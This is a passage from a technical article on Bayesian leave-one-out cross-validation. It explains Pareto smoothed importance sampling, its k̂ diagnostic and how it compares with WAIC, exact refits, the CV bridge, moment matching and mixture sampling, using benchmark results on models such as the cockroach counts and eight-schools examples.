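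Informative priors lower the leverages. In the eight-schools model, if the mean μ and standard deviation τ of the schools' true effects were known, school i would have leverage τ²/(τ² + σ_i²), where σ_i is the standard error of its estimate. Its weights would have infinite variance whenever τ ≥ σ_i. Each school has its own parameter and only one observation to inform it, so hierarchical models like this one can have infinite-variance weights even when n is large.

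The leverage doesn't depend on the observed value y_i, so an outlier in this model has the same true tail index as other observations with the same inputs. But it can look much worse in a finite number of draws. Take a leverage of 0.1 and a draw whose fitted value lies two posterior standard deviations from the mean, on the side away from y_i. This draw has 2.3 times the weight of a draw at the posterior mean if the residual is 1σ, and 54 times the weight if the residual is 6σ. The outlier's weights therefore spread over several orders of magnitude long before the draws reach the part of the tail that the theory describes.

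Even bounded weights can behave this way. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that reweights 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution to represent a normal one, which guarantees bounded weights. In 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero, because the bound was far larger than any weight that 10,000 draws could reach. A proof of finite variance is therefore not enough, and one has to check the computed weights.

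### Smoothing the largest weights

Above a high cutoff u, the tails of most common distributions look approximately like a generalised Pareto distribution. With scale β and positive shape k, its upper tail is

$$\Pr(r>w\mid r>u)=\Big(1+k\,\frac{w-u}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/k}.$$

PSIS fits this curve to the largest weights, then replaces those weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. It follows these steps for each observation i:

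1. Sort the S raw weights and take the M largest, where M is the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down. With 4,000 draws, M is 189.
2. Use the next-largest weight as the cutoff u, and estimate the shape k̂ and scale β̂ from the M weights above it.
3. Replace the z-th smallest of those M weights, for z from 1 to M, with the fitted quantile at probability (z − ½)/M:

$$w_z=u+\frac{\hat\beta}{\hat k}\left[\left(1-\frac{z-\frac12}{M}\right)^{-\hat k}-1\right].$$

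4. Lower any smoothed weight that exceeds the largest raw weight to that value.
5. Use the resulting weights in the weighted average of the likelihoods, and take the logarithm.

The quantiles approximate the expected values of M ordered draws from the fitted tail. If the tail follows an exact power law with k = 0.7, the largest of 189 raw weights falls between 22 and 190 times the cutoff in 80% of runs. With the correct k, the formula sets this weight to 64 times the cutoff, before the cap in step 4. The estimate then depends on a curve fitted to all 189 weights instead of the random size of the largest one.

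An older remedy, Edward Ionides's truncation method, caps each weight at √S times the average weight. This also guarantees finite variance, but it often cuts too much and adds bias. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* compares raw, truncated and smoothed weights on a one-dimensional problem with tail indices k from about 0.2 to 0.9. Smoothing always had a smaller error than the raw weights, and it had a larger error than truncation only at intermediate numbers of draws when k was close to 0.5.

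Smoothing helps less in harder problems. When Silva and Zanella simulated linear regressions with up to three times as many coefficients as observations, smoothing reduced the mean squared error of the raw estimate by at most about 40%, when the ratio of coefficients to observations was around 0.35. With many more coefficients, both the raw and smoothed estimates failed. The estimated shape k̂ may be more useful than the smoothing, because it indicates when neither estimate is usable.

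### The k̂ threshold

The raw weights have finite variance when k̂ is below 0.5, and in 2016 Vehtari and colleagues recommended a warning above that value, although they had already seen good results up to 0.7. Smoothing gives the estimate finite variance above 0.5 as well, so convergence slows down there but doesn't fail suddenly. For k clearly between 0.5 and 1, the error shrinks in proportion to S^(k−1), where S is the number of draws, so halving it takes 2^(1/(1−k)) times as many draws. A related rule of thumb puts the number of draws needed for an error of about 10% at 10^(1/(1−k)).

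| Tail index k | Draws for an error of about 10% | Factor in draws to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | about 4 |
| 0.6 | 320 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | about 1,000 |

Solving the rule of thumb for k gives the largest tail index that S draws can handle, 1 − 1/log₁₀S. The full threshold is

$$\hat k<\min\!\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\right).$$

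The limit is 0.5 with 100 draws, 0.67 with 1,000, and 0.7 with about 2,200 or more. It stops rising at 0.7 because above that value the bias of the estimate outweighs its random variation, however many draws there are. A standard error computed from the draws measures only the random variation, so it would be too small.

The R package loo, which most Stan users rely on for PSIS, adopted this threshold in 2024. According to its changelog on CRAN, earlier versions labelled values below 0.5 "good" and those from 0.5 to 0.7 "ok". The new version merges these two ranges when there are at least 2,200 draws. Values between the threshold and 1 are labelled "bad", and those above 1 "very bad". True importance weights for leave-one-out always have a finite mean, so their true tail index can't exceed 1. An estimate above 1 means that the available draws look as if they came from a distribution without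 a finite mean.

Extra draws do little to help when k̂ values are high. In Silva and Zanella's test on a regression with 100 observations and 100 coefficients, the mean squared error of PSIS fell roughly in proportion to S^(−0.09), where S is the number of draws. Ten times as many draws would therefore reduce the error by only 19%, instead of the usual 90%. They also fitted regressions to gene-expression data from 93 bladder cancer patients. The share of observations with k̂ above 0.7 was 24% with half as many coefficients as patients, 86% with equal numbers and 99% with twice as many, as one would expect from the leverages.

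A few high k̂ values in an otherwise easy model often point to outliers or a poor choice of noise distribution. In the preprint of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2022) fitted regressions for 105 proteins to data from 283 breast cancer tumours. With normal noise, 352 of the roughly 30,000 held-out observations had k̂ above 0.7. Switching to Student-t noise, whose heavier tails let the model accommodate outliers without moving its coefficients much, reduced that number to 53.

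A guide to loo by Stan's developers gives a similar example with counts of cockroaches in 262 apartments. A Poisson model, which forces the variance of a count to equal its mean, had 17 observations with k̂ above 0.7, nine of them above 1. A negative binomial model, which allows a larger variance, had one above 0.7. A separate check of its predictive distributions showed that the second model still failed to capture some features of the data, so low k̂ values indicate only that the reweighting probably worked, not that the model fits well.

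### Why PSIS errs upward

When PSIS fails, it usually makes the model look better than it is. The log score is minus the logarithm of the average weight, and a run is most likely to miss the rare draws with huge weights. Without them the average weight is too small, so the estimated density of y_i is too high. A run that includes one gives an estimate that is too low, but not by enough to compensate on average. In the invented example with one rare draw in 20,000, the estimates average −1.86 over many runs, about 0.4 nats above the correct −2.25.

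For raw weights, this follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of the weights is unbiased, and minus the logarithm is a convex function, so

$$\mathrm{E}\big[-\log\bar r\big]\;\ge\;-\log\mathrm{E}[\bar r]=\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$

When the weights are well behaved, the bias is about half the squared relative standard error of the average weight. A relative standard error of 10% gives a bias of only 0.005 nats for one observation, but the bias has the same sign for every observation, so it adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 such observations. When the weights have a heavy tail, the formula underestimates the bias. The smoothing can add to the optimism because it replaces the most extreme weights with more moderate ones. Vehtari and Bockting found an upward error in all their test cases where PSIS had a bias large enough to matter.

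The optimism is limited, because the PSIS estimate can't exceed the model's score on its own training data. Draws with lower likelihoods always get at least as much weight as draws with higher ones, and smoothing preserves that order, so the weighted average of the likelihoods can't exceed the plain average, which is the training score. At worst, PSIS fails to correct for overfitting at all. The optimism is still dangerous in model comparison, because it tends to raise scores most for the models with the most influential observations, which are often the most flexible or the worst fitting.

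### Why PSIS replaced WAIC

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010, estimates the same quantity from the same draws. It takes the training score and subtracts a penalty, the posterior variance of each observation's log-likelihood:

$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}_{\text{WAIC}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s}p(y_i\mid\theta_s)\Big)-\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\log p(y_i\mid\theta_s)\big)\Big].$$

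For the five draws that began this section's first example (0.20, 0.25, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10), this gives −1.75, close to the harmonic mean's −1.72. The two methods agree as the data grow, for models where each observation comes to matter less and less. Vehtari and colleagues explain both the agreement and its limits with a series expansion. Let F(α) be the sum over observations of the log of the posterior average of p(y_i | θ)^α. The training score is F(1), exact leave-one-out is −F(−1), and

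$$\begin{aligned}\text{LOO}&=F'(0)-\tfrac12F''(0)+\tfrac16F'''(0)-\tfrac1{24}F''''(0)+\dots\\ \text{WAIC}&=F'(0)-\tfrac12F''(0)+\tfrac16F'''(0)+\tfrac1{24}F''''(0)+\dots\end{aligned}$$

WAIC's first three terms match those of leave-one-out. From the fourth term on, they match those of the training score, so WAIC is too optimistic when the later terms matter.

The linear model with known noise variance shows how large the error gets. If the model is correct and σ = 1, the average scores per observation are as follows.

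| Leverage | Training score | WAIC | Exact LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.376 | −1.471 | −1.472 |
| 0.5 | −1.288 | −1.663 | −1.766 |
| 0.7 | −1.272 | −1.727 | −2.021 |
| 0.9 | −1.266 | −1.761 | −2.570 |

WAIC is off by 0.001 nats per observation at a leverage of 0.1 and by 0.8 nats at a leverage of 0.9. As the leverage approaches 1, the exact leave-one-out score falls without limit, but the average penalty in WAIC never exceeds half a nat.

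Vehtari and colleagues saw the same thing when they multiplied the eight schools' estimated effects by factors from 0.1 to 4 and left the standard errors unchanged. Larger factors make the schools look more different, so each school's estimate depends more on its own data and its leverage rises. All the methods largely agreed up to a factor of about 1.5. At larger factors, WAIC and the importance-sampling estimates eventually diverged from exact leave-one-out, with PSIS staying closest.

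In simulated versions of the eight-schools data with little variation between schools, WAIC predicted performance on new data slightly better than even exact leave-one-out. Its estimate is pulled towards the training score, which reduces variance and adds little bias when leverage is low. Importance sampling with very severe truncation of the weights gave almost the same results as WAIC, so one can think of WAIC as leave-one-out with the largest weights truncated.

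The main practical reason to use PSIS is its diagnostic, k̂. WAIC is just as quick to compute, but theory connects k̂ to the error of the PSIS estimate. For WAIC, Vehtari and colleagues could offer only a rule based on simulations, that the result shouldn't be trusted if any observation's penalty exceeds 0.4. In the linear model above, the average penalty reaches 0.4 at a leverage of about 0.55, where WAIC is already 0.14 nats too high per observation. By the rule of thumb for k, PSIS needs fewer than 200 draws at that leverage.

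## When can PSIS, and even exact refits, be trusted?

Exact refits, like PSIS, estimate held-out densities from a finite number of draws, and for some models their total score is off by tens of nats. This matters because refitting the model without each observation is the natural way to check PSIS, and analysts usually trust the refits when the scores disagree. Vehtari and Bockting measured the errors of both methods against a more accurate reference and tested whether someone with a single run could tell how large its error was.

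### How a refit can miss the answer

Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*. They drew 29 observations from a standard normal distribution, set a thirtieth by hand, and fitted a normal model with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. For this model, a Student-t formula gives the exact density of the thirtieth observation given the others. As they moved that observation from 0 to 20, the estimates from PSIS and from refits both drifted away from the exact log score, which was −44.3 at 20.

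The refit draws its parameters from the correct posterior, given only the 29 ordinary observations, and averages the density of the outlier over those draws. Nearly all of the draws have σ close to 1, and with σ = 1 the outlier, at 20, has a log density of about −201. The exact average is much higher because it includes values of σ near 4, which contribute most of it. Given 29 observations with a spread of about 1, those values are so improbable that no realistic run would contain one, so the refit's score is too low.

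Jensen's inequality, which pushes PSIS scores upward, pushes refit scores downward:

$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\log\frac1S\sum_s p(y_i\mid\theta_s)\Big]\;\le\;\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$

When PSIS and refits disagree by a lot, the true value therefore probably lies between them.

### The benchmark

Vehtari and Bockting assembled 37 combinations of a model and a data set, 19 for leave-one-out and 18 for leave-one-group-out. The outcomes include measurements, counts, yes-or-no answers and ordered categories. The smallest models have four parameters and the largest has 1,601, and the number of folds ranges from 18 to 1,000. Most of the models are hierarchical. Thirteen combinations repeat one of the other 24 with the group-specific parameters integrated out, which changes the computation but not the quantity being estimated.

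They ran each method 100 times per combination, with 4,000 draws from four chains each time. The data and folds stayed the same and only the random seed changed, so all the variation between runs was computation error. Each run also estimated its own error, and they compared these estimates with the actual errors over the 100 runs.

The benchmark's combinations were chosen to make the methods fail, and several came from earlier papers about difficult cases. The share of combinations on which a method failed therefore doesn't indicate how often it fails in ordinary use, and Vehtari and Bockting note that PSIS is often accurate enough in practice. The benchmark is more useful for learning which warning signs accompany large errors.

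### The CV bridge

To measure the error of a refit, one needs something more accurate than a refit. Vehtari and Bockting's reference, the CV bridge, uses the fact that the held-out density is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{p(y)}{p(y_{-i})}.$$

A marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and it is also the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. Bridge sampling, which Meng and Wong developed in 1996, uses draws from two distributions to estimate the ratio of their normalizing constants. Here the two distributions are the full posterior and the reduced posterior, which leaves out the fold.

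Let ℓ_s be the likelihood of the held-out data under draw s. The estimate λ solves

$$\lambda=\frac{\displaystyle\frac1S\sum_{\text{reduced}}\frac{\ell_s}{\omega_f\,\ell_s+\omega_r\,\lambda}}{\displaystyle\frac1S\sum_{\text{full}}\frac{1}{\omega_f\,\ell_s+\omega_r\,\lambda}}.$$

The weights ω_f and ω_r are the full and reduced draws' shares of the total effective sample size, which accounts for autocorrelation between MCMC draws. Since λ appears on both sides of the equation, the program starts from a guess and substitutes repeatedly until the value stops changing.

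Both ordinary methods are extreme cases of this formula. With ω_r = 1, λ is the plain average of the likelihoods over the reduced draws, which is the refit estimate. With ω_f = 1, it is the harmonic mean over the full draws, which is the PSIS estimate before smoothing. Between the extremes, no single draw can dominate. With equal weights, no draw can contribute more than twice as much to the numerator or the denominator as a draw whose likelihood equals λ. In the plain refit average, by contrast, a draw with 1,000 times the typical likelihood counts 1,000 times as much as a typical draw.

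The CV bridge needs a refit for every fold, so it doesn't save time, but anyone who has already run the refits can get it from the same draws with little extra computation. It requires the full-data and reduced-data posteriors to overlap. Vehtari and Bockting compare the median log-likelihood of the held-out data between the two sets of draws, and reject the plain estimate for a fold if the medians differ by more than 50 nats. They then shift the full-data draws to the mean of the reduced-data draws and check again.

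For the reference values, they used 16,000 draws from each posterior and averaged 100 runs. The bias should be inversely proportional to the number of draws, so a sizeable bias would change the average between 4,000 and 16,000 draws. The average moved by at most 0.13 nats for 23 of the 24 references and by 0.31 for the other, which implies a remaining bias of about 0.1 nats at most. This check would miss a bias that doesn't shrink with more draws, so they also compared the references with PSIS after integrating out the group parameters, which shares none of the computation. The two agreed to within 0.38 nats on 11 of the 13 integrated combinations. They used the bridge itself as the reference for 21 of the original 24 models and the integrated model for the other three.

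### Predicting the error from one run

An analyst normally has only one run, so any estimate of the score's error has to come from the same draws as the score. Vehtari and Bockting estimate both the random part of this error and its bias. Let e_i be the standard error of fold i's log score, meaning how much that score would typically vary with a new random seed. The fold's predicted bias is e_i²/2, downward for refits and upward for PSIS, and these biases add up over the folds.

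For refits the random part is simple, because each fold has its own draws and the errors are independent. If R is the standard error of the total, then R² is the sum of the e_i², so the predicted bias is −R²/2. The predicted root-mean-square error is

$$\sqrt{R^2+\tfrac14R^4}.$$

Vehtari and Bockting's rule is to trust a set of refits if this is below 1 nat, which is equivalent to R < 0.91. With 1,000 equally difficult folds, each fold's standard error would have to be below 0.029 nats.

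PSIS uses the same draws for every fold, so its fold errors are correlated. A draw with an unusually small noise variance, for example, gives most observations a higher density, and a run with too many such draws overestimates many folds at once. Let ψ_{i,s} be the effect on fold i's log score of giving draw s slightly more weight. For independent draws, the variance of the total is then

$$\sum_s\Big(\sum_i\psi_{i,s}\Big)^2\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_i\sum_s\psi_{i,s}^2.$$

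The formula on the left adds a draw's effects over all folds before squaring, so effects in the same direction accumulate. The formula on the right treats the folds as independent. (For MCMC draws, both need an adjustment for the resemblance between successive draws.)

When there are many folds, even a very weak correlation between their errors can greatly increase the variance of the total. With 1,000 equally difficult folds, an average correlation of 0.002 triples it. On seven combinations where PSIS usually passed the trust rule, the standard error that assumes independence was 0.58 to 0.95 times the actual spread between runs. Its 95% intervals contained the true error in 81% of runs, compared with 94% once the covariance was included. The loo package combines the fold errors as if they were independent, so the standard error it reports for the total tends to be too small. A user in the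 Stan forum thread *Mcse in loo 2.0* suggests adding up the fold standard errors, but this would assume perfect correlation and probably overestimate the error.

A run without the rare extreme draws also misses their contribution to the variance. Vehtari and Bockting therefore fit a generalised Pareto tail to the largest values and compute the bias from the fitted curve. For refits, they also compute the standard error from it. The fitted curve can have infinite variance, so they cut it off at a plausible maximum. Refits often have a natural limit. For instance, a Poisson model can't give a count of 10 a probability above 0.125, whatever its mean. The largest likelihood among the full-data draws often gives a tighter limit, because a fit that includes the observation usually gives it a higher density than one that doesn't.

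Vehtari and Bockting advise against subtracting the predicted bias from the score, because the formula is accurate only when the bias is small and the subtraction would add the predictor's noise. Instead, they use the sign of the bias to widen the error interval on the side where the true value probably lies.

For PSIS, the trust rule also requires k̂ ≤ 0.7 in every fold. The 1-nat limit is a convention. If two models differ by 20 nats, an error of 3 nats won't change which one scores better, but it could if they differ by 2 nats.

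### How PSIS performed

PSIS was accurate when every k̂ was at most 0.7. Two of the 24 original combinations met this condition in almost every run: a hierarchical model with Student-t noise and 144 observations, and a regression with 55 parameters and 407 observations. Two other models, a negative binomial regression and a capture-recapture model (used to estimate the size of animal populations), had root-mean-square errors of at most 0.5 nats even though some folds exceeded the threshold. Only 11% and 1% of their runs, respectively, passed the trust rule.

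These false alarms arise because the rule depends on the worst fold, so one unusual observation among hundreds can make a run fail. Such a fold can have little effect on the total. In the Stan guide to loo, refitting the negative binomial model without the one flagged observation changed the total only from −895.6 to −895.5.

On the other 20 combinations, many folds had k̂ above 0.7 and PSIS gave totals that were too high. The predicted bias had the right sign wherever the bias was large enough to matter, but it was mostly 4 to 17 times too small. For a hierarchical model of cockroach counts, the predicted bias was about 10 nats and the actual bias was 249 nats. This is consistent with what Vehtari and colleagues had warned about error estimates when k̂ is above 0.7.

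On six combinations, the predicted error was below 1 nat but the actual root-mean-square error was between 1.1 and 3.4 nats, and only the k̂ check stopped the rule from accepting those runs. A small predicted error is not enough reason to trust PSIS. More draws seldom helped. When Vehtari and Bockting increased the number of draws from 4,000 to 16,000, the bias fell at the usual Monte Carlo rate on only two combinations.

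PSIS did worst when whole groups were left out, overestimating the total by 7 to 340 nats. *Approximating leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2025) compares leaving out single answers with leaving out whole people in the same fit. Twenty people each answered 24 questions about verbal aggression, and the model gave each person several parameters of their own. When one answer was left out at a time, all 480 values of k̂ were below 0.7, but when one person was left out at a time, all 20 were at least 0.7 and half were above 1. A person's other 23 answers still help determine their parameters when one is removed, but when all 24 are removed, only the distribution that everyone shares is left to do so.

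### How exact refits performed

Refits did much better. On 18 of the 24 original combinations, their average error was at most 0.36 nats and their root-mean-square error was below 1 nat. On a nineteenth, the hierarchical model of cockroach counts, their bias was only −0.65 nats, but the results varied by about 1.1 nats between runs. On the other five, their bias ranged from −5 to −78 nats.

The largest of these errors came from a model that was too narrow for the data. Two Poisson regressions of the cockroach counts, each with four parameters, had biases of −17 and −78 nats. The counts vary far more than a Poisson distribution allows, so a few apartments' counts lie far in the tails of their predictive distributions, like the outlier at 20 in the normal model. Using four times as many draws reduced the larger bias only from −78 to −69 nats.

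Small errors can also add up over many folds. In leave-one-group-out for a model of answers from 316 people, the total had a bias of −5 nats, although no fold had a large error. That averages only 0.016 nats per fold, which by the half-squared rule corresponds to a standard error of about 0.18 nats in each. The bias of the total grows in proportion to the number of folds, while its random error grows only with the square root of that number.

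The remaining failures came from influential groups. Two models of pupil size, with 20 people and typically 120 measurements for each, had biases of about −48 nats. When a person's data are left out, the refit can only draw that person's parameters from the population distribution, and few draws make all 120 measurements reasonably likely. If people's true means vary as much as single measurements do, the 120 measurements determine a person's mean to within about 0.09 of that spread. Even for an average person, only about 7% of draws from the population come that close, and only about half a percent do if a second parameter has to match equally well. Integrating out these parameters removed the bias entirely for one model but only reduced it to −30 nats for the other.

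The trust rule rejected every run on these five combinations. It accepted between 82% and 100% of runs on 16 of the 18 combinations where refits were accurate. It rejected almost every run on the other two, which were false alarms because the actual errors were about 0.7 nats. The size of the predicted bias was less reliable. It was −40 nats where the actual bias was −78, and −20 for one of the pupil models, but too large for three other combinations. The sign was always right, which made the widened intervals useful. For one of the pupil models, the ordinary 95% interval never contained the true error, while the widened one always did.

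The k̂ diagnostic is less useful for refits. Paananen and colleagues computed it from the likelihood values of the refit's own draws, and it flagged the biased runs in their outlier example. But k̂ measures how heavy the tail looks and doesn't account for the likelihood's maximum. If that maximum is not far above the largest value among the draws, k̂ can be high even when the average is accurate. Vehtari and Bockting's predicted error uses the maximum, so they need no separate k̂ check for refits.

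These results also affect how to read earlier tests of PSIS, many of which treated refits as exact. For the milder of the two Poisson regressions, PSIS was 21 nats too high and the refits were 17 nats too low, so using the refits as the truth would have put the error of PSIS at 38 nats. For the other, the apparent error would have been 139 nats instead of 61. Vehtari and Bockting list Bindoff (2026), *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability*, among these earlier tests. It uses a hierarchical model's structure to predict where PSIS will fail. The earlier conclusions should still hold for models that fit reasonably well and have no extremely influential observations, since refits are accurate there.

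### Three models of the same counts

The cockroach data show that a high k̂ can have quite different causes. Vehtari (2017), in *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison*, fitted several models to these counts, three of which are also in the benchmark: the Poisson regression, the negative binomial regression, and a hierarchical Poisson model. The hierarchical model gives each apartment its own intercept, so it has more parameters than observations.

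A useful clue is the effective number of parameters, which the loo package calculates as the training score minus the leave-one-out score. According to the Stan guide, it should be similar to or below the actual number of parameters if the model is well specified.

| Model | Actual parameters | Effective parameters | Bias of PSIS (nats) | Bias of refits (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 5 | 8.5 | under 0.4 | under 0.4 |
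| Poisson | 4 | 274 | +21 | −17 |
| Poisson with an intercept per apartment | 267 | 165 | +249 | −0.65 |

An effective number of parameters of 274 can't reflect flexibility in a model with only four parameters. The Poisson model predicts some apartments very badly, and those apartments strongly influence its coefficients. A plot of data simulated from the fitted model also shows the poor fit, because the simulated counts vary much less than the real ones. Here the computational failure is a sign of a poor model, and switching to the negative binomial makes more sense than computing the Poisson score more accurately.

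The error doesn't change which of these two models comes out ahead either. Vehtari found the negative binomial ahead by 4,596 nats (standard error 680) after repairing the computation with moment matching, and by 4,574 nats with the flagged PSIS values left as they were. The error of 22 nats is too small to matter next to a gap of that size.

The model with an intercept per apartment is different because it has no obvious flaw. Its effective number of parameters is below the actual number but very large for 262 observations. As in the eight-schools model, each group has only one observation, and PSIS flagged 202 of the 262 folds. If Vehtari had ignored the warnings, this model would have appeared to beat the negative binomial by 275 nats, with a standard error of 18.5. In ten-fold cross-validation, the difference was 1.7 nats, with a standard error of 6.5.

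## What can be done when the diagnostics flag a problem?

Some high k̂ values can be left alone. Vehtari suggests dropping a model without fixing its score if other checks already rule it out, and tolerating a few high values early in an analysis. Accuracy matters more at the end, when the remaining models have similar scores. Some warnings are false, as can happen with a censored observation, where the analyst knows only that the value lies beyond some limit. If the model gives that outcome a probability close to 1, k̂ can be high even though the weights barely vary.

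When a run has fewer than about 2,200 draws and k̂ is between the threshold and 0.7, a longer run may be enough. When k̂ is above 0.7, *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models* (Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues, 2026), the manual of the loo package, recommends moving the draws, sampling from a different distribution, refitting without the flagged observations, switching to K-fold, or using a model that is more robust to outliers.

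### Refitting without the flagged observations

The most direct repair is to refit the model once for each flagged observation, leaving that observation out, and replace only those observations' terms in the PSIS sum. In the running example of 1,000 observations and half an hour per fit, seven flagged observations take three and a half hours to refit, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. Ten-fold cross-validation always takes ten fits, so the two methods take about as long as each other when about ten observations are flagged.

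With fewer than ten flagged observations, refitting the model once for each takes less computing time than ten-fold cross-validation, and it adds no training-size bias because each refit still leaves out only one observation. With far more than ten, the refits become impractical. The cockroach model with an intercept per apartment had 202 flagged folds, which means 202 refits instead of ten. With 12 or 15 flagged observations, the refits may be worth the extra hour or two for a model with many parameters, where ten-fold cross-validation has a larger bias.

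Flagged observations are often outliers, and refits tend to underestimate the densities of outliers, so refitting can replace a score that is too high with one that is too low. The CV bridge avoids most of this error and adds very little computation after the refits are done.

Refitting the model for a random sample of observations and scaling up the result works poorly. Silva and Zanella tested this on three classification data sets, with a fixed total number of draws. For every sample size they tried, the error was much larger than that of their own method, which samples from a mixture. A small sample made the estimate depend heavily on which observations were in it, while a large one left too few draws for each refit.

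### Moment matching

Moment matching moves the existing draws towards the posterior without observation i, which takes no new MCMC run. The importance weights already give a rough estimate of where that posterior lies. Let θ̄ be the plain mean of the draws and θ̄_w their weighted mean. The first step shifts every draw by the difference and computes new weights:

$$\tilde\theta_s=\theta_s+\bar\theta_w-\bar\theta,\qquad \tilde r_s=\frac{p(\tilde\theta_s)\prod_{j\neq i}p(y_j\mid\tilde\theta_s)}{p(\theta_s)\prod_{j}p(y_j\mid\theta_s)}.$$

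The numerator is the density the draws should have, at the new position, and the denominator is the density they came from, at the old position. If k̂ is still too high, the algorithm also rescales the draws to match the weighted variances, and then the covariances. Each round evaluates the posterior density once per draw for each flagged observation, and loo stops after 30 rounds by default. This is usually far less work than a refit, because MCMC typically evaluates the density and its gradient many times to produce one draw.

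In the earlier example of a linear model with known noise, where the observation had a leverage of 0.1 and a residual of 6σ, one draw had 54 times the weight of a draw at the posterior mean. After an exact shift, it has 1.2 times the weight. But the shift doesn't change the true tail index, which still equals the leverage. For an observation with leverage 0.8, the algorithm also has to spread the draws out more, and it has to estimate how much from unreliable weights.

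Paananen, Bürkner and colleagues demonstrate moment matching on a Poisson regression of the cockroach counts in *Avoiding model refits in leave-one-out cross-validation with moment matching*. PSIS flagged 20 of the 262 observations. After matching, every k̂ was below 0.7, and the estimated total log predictive density fell from −5,461 to −5,478 nats.

That correction was in the right direction, but Vehtari and Bockting found that others are not. They compared matched scores with their accurate reference values:

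| Model | Parameters | Folds | Bias of PSIS (nats) | Bias after matching (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression, first version | 4 | 262 | +61 | +1.3 |
| Poisson regression, second version | 4 | 262 | +21 | +1.0 |
| Capture-recapture model | 394 | 387 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Rasch model of test answers | 1,006 | 1,000 | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Poisson with an intercept per apartment | 267 | 262 | +249 | +263 |

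Both large improvements were in models with four parameters, and the three models that got worse have more parameters than folds. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. Matching estimates the shift from the same draws that it then reweights. With hundreds of parameters, it can more easily overfit those draws and lower k̂ without improving the score. Vehtari and Bockting tried fitting the transformation on half of the draws and computing the score on the other half. This removed the bias, but the variance rose so much that the total error didn't fall.

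They therefore use moment matching only as a check on the plain PSIS score. They accept that score if matching brings k̂ to 0.7 or below in every flagged fold and the predicted error of PSIS is below 1 nat. The check applies only if fewer than 8% of the folds have a high k̂ (fewer than 80 in the running example).

The check correctly accepted flagged runs on nine of the 24 combinations of model and data tested, but it also accepted some bad ones. For a hierarchical model with normal noise, 35 of 100 runs passed, and 26 of those had errors above 1 nat. For a Gaussian process regression, 11 of the 12 runs that passed had errors above 1 nat. None of these errors exceeded 2.6 nats, so the check is good enough for most comparisons but not for very close ones.

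### Sampling from a mixture

PSIS fails when the full posterior almost never visits the region that matters once observation i is gone. Silva and Zanella instead draw from a distribution that visits all such regions, a mixture of the n leave-one-out posteriors:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid y)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p(y_j\mid\theta)}.$$

Each term of the sum is the full posterior with one observation removed. MCMC can sample from this density directly, using only the n likelihood values it already computes. In Silva and Zanella's experiments, Stan took only slightly longer to sample from it than from the ordinary posterior, so the method requires about one extra fit for all n observations.

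For observation i, draw s gets the weight

$$v_{i,s}=\frac{1/p(y_i\mid\theta_s)}{\sum_{j}1/p(y_j\mid\theta_s)},$$

and the estimate is again a weighted average of likelihoods, which simplifies to

$$\hat p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{\sum_s u_s}{\sum_s v_{i,s}},\qquad u_s=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/p(y_j\mid\theta_s)}.$$

The numerator of v is one of the positive terms in its denominator, so no weight can exceed 1. If a draw gives three observations likelihoods of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.001, their ordinary importance weights are 5, 4 and 1,000, and their mixture weights are 5/1,009, 4/1,009 and 1,000/1,009.

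The bound is of little use unless the sampler also finds the important draws. In the earlier invented example, one draw in 20,000 gave y_i a likelihood of 0.00001, and most runs of 4,000 draws contained no such draw. If there are 99 other observations whose inverse likelihoods average 4.5 at every parameter value, the mixture density raises the share of these rare draws from 0.005% to about 1.1%, so a run of 4,000 contains about 44 of them.

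Silva and Zanella proved that the estimates have finite asymptotic variance under very mild conditions, regardless of the leverages. On the bladder cancer data, with half as many input variables as patients, the average squared error per observation was 0.001, compared with 0.17 for PSIS. With as many variables as patients, it was 0.29, compared with 3.1 for PSIS. The advantage was smaller but consistent on three classification data sets, where PSIS had squared errors 1.5 to 9 times as large.

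### When a few components dominate

Observation i's share of the mixture is proportional to 1/p(y_i | y_−i), so observations that are hard to predict get more draws. This is sensible up to a point, since their densities are usually the hardest to estimate. But the share grows exponentially as the log predictive density falls, so an observation that the model predicts 10 nats worse than another gets a share about 22,000 times as large.

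When a single observation takes up nearly the whole mixture, the method is close to a refit without that observation. The observation's term then makes up almost all of the sum of inverse likelihoods, so u_s is nearly equal to the observation's likelihood. The average of u_s therefore has the same heavy upper tail that makes refits unreliable for outliers, and this average enters the estimate for every fold. Few draws are left for the other observations. The mixture can also have several separate peaks, and MCMC chains may get stuck in different ones.

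In Vehtari and Bockting's benchmark, the mixture method had a root-mean-square error below 1 nat on 18 of 35 combinations, compared with 14 for PSIS. The mixture method failed whenever they left out whole groups without first integrating out the group parameters. Log densities of whole groups can easily differ by tens of nats, so a few groups dominated. It also failed on several single-observation problems where the bounded weights of some folds were concentrated on very few draws. On one of the four-parameter Poisson regressions, its bias was +118 nats, about twice that of PSIS.

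### Balancing the mixture

Silva and Zanella had noted that one can multiply each term of the mixture by any positive constant α_j and still get a consistent estimate. They saw no major gain from this in a preliminary test, and used equal constants. Vehtari and Bockting (2026) choose the constants so that every observation gets about the same share:

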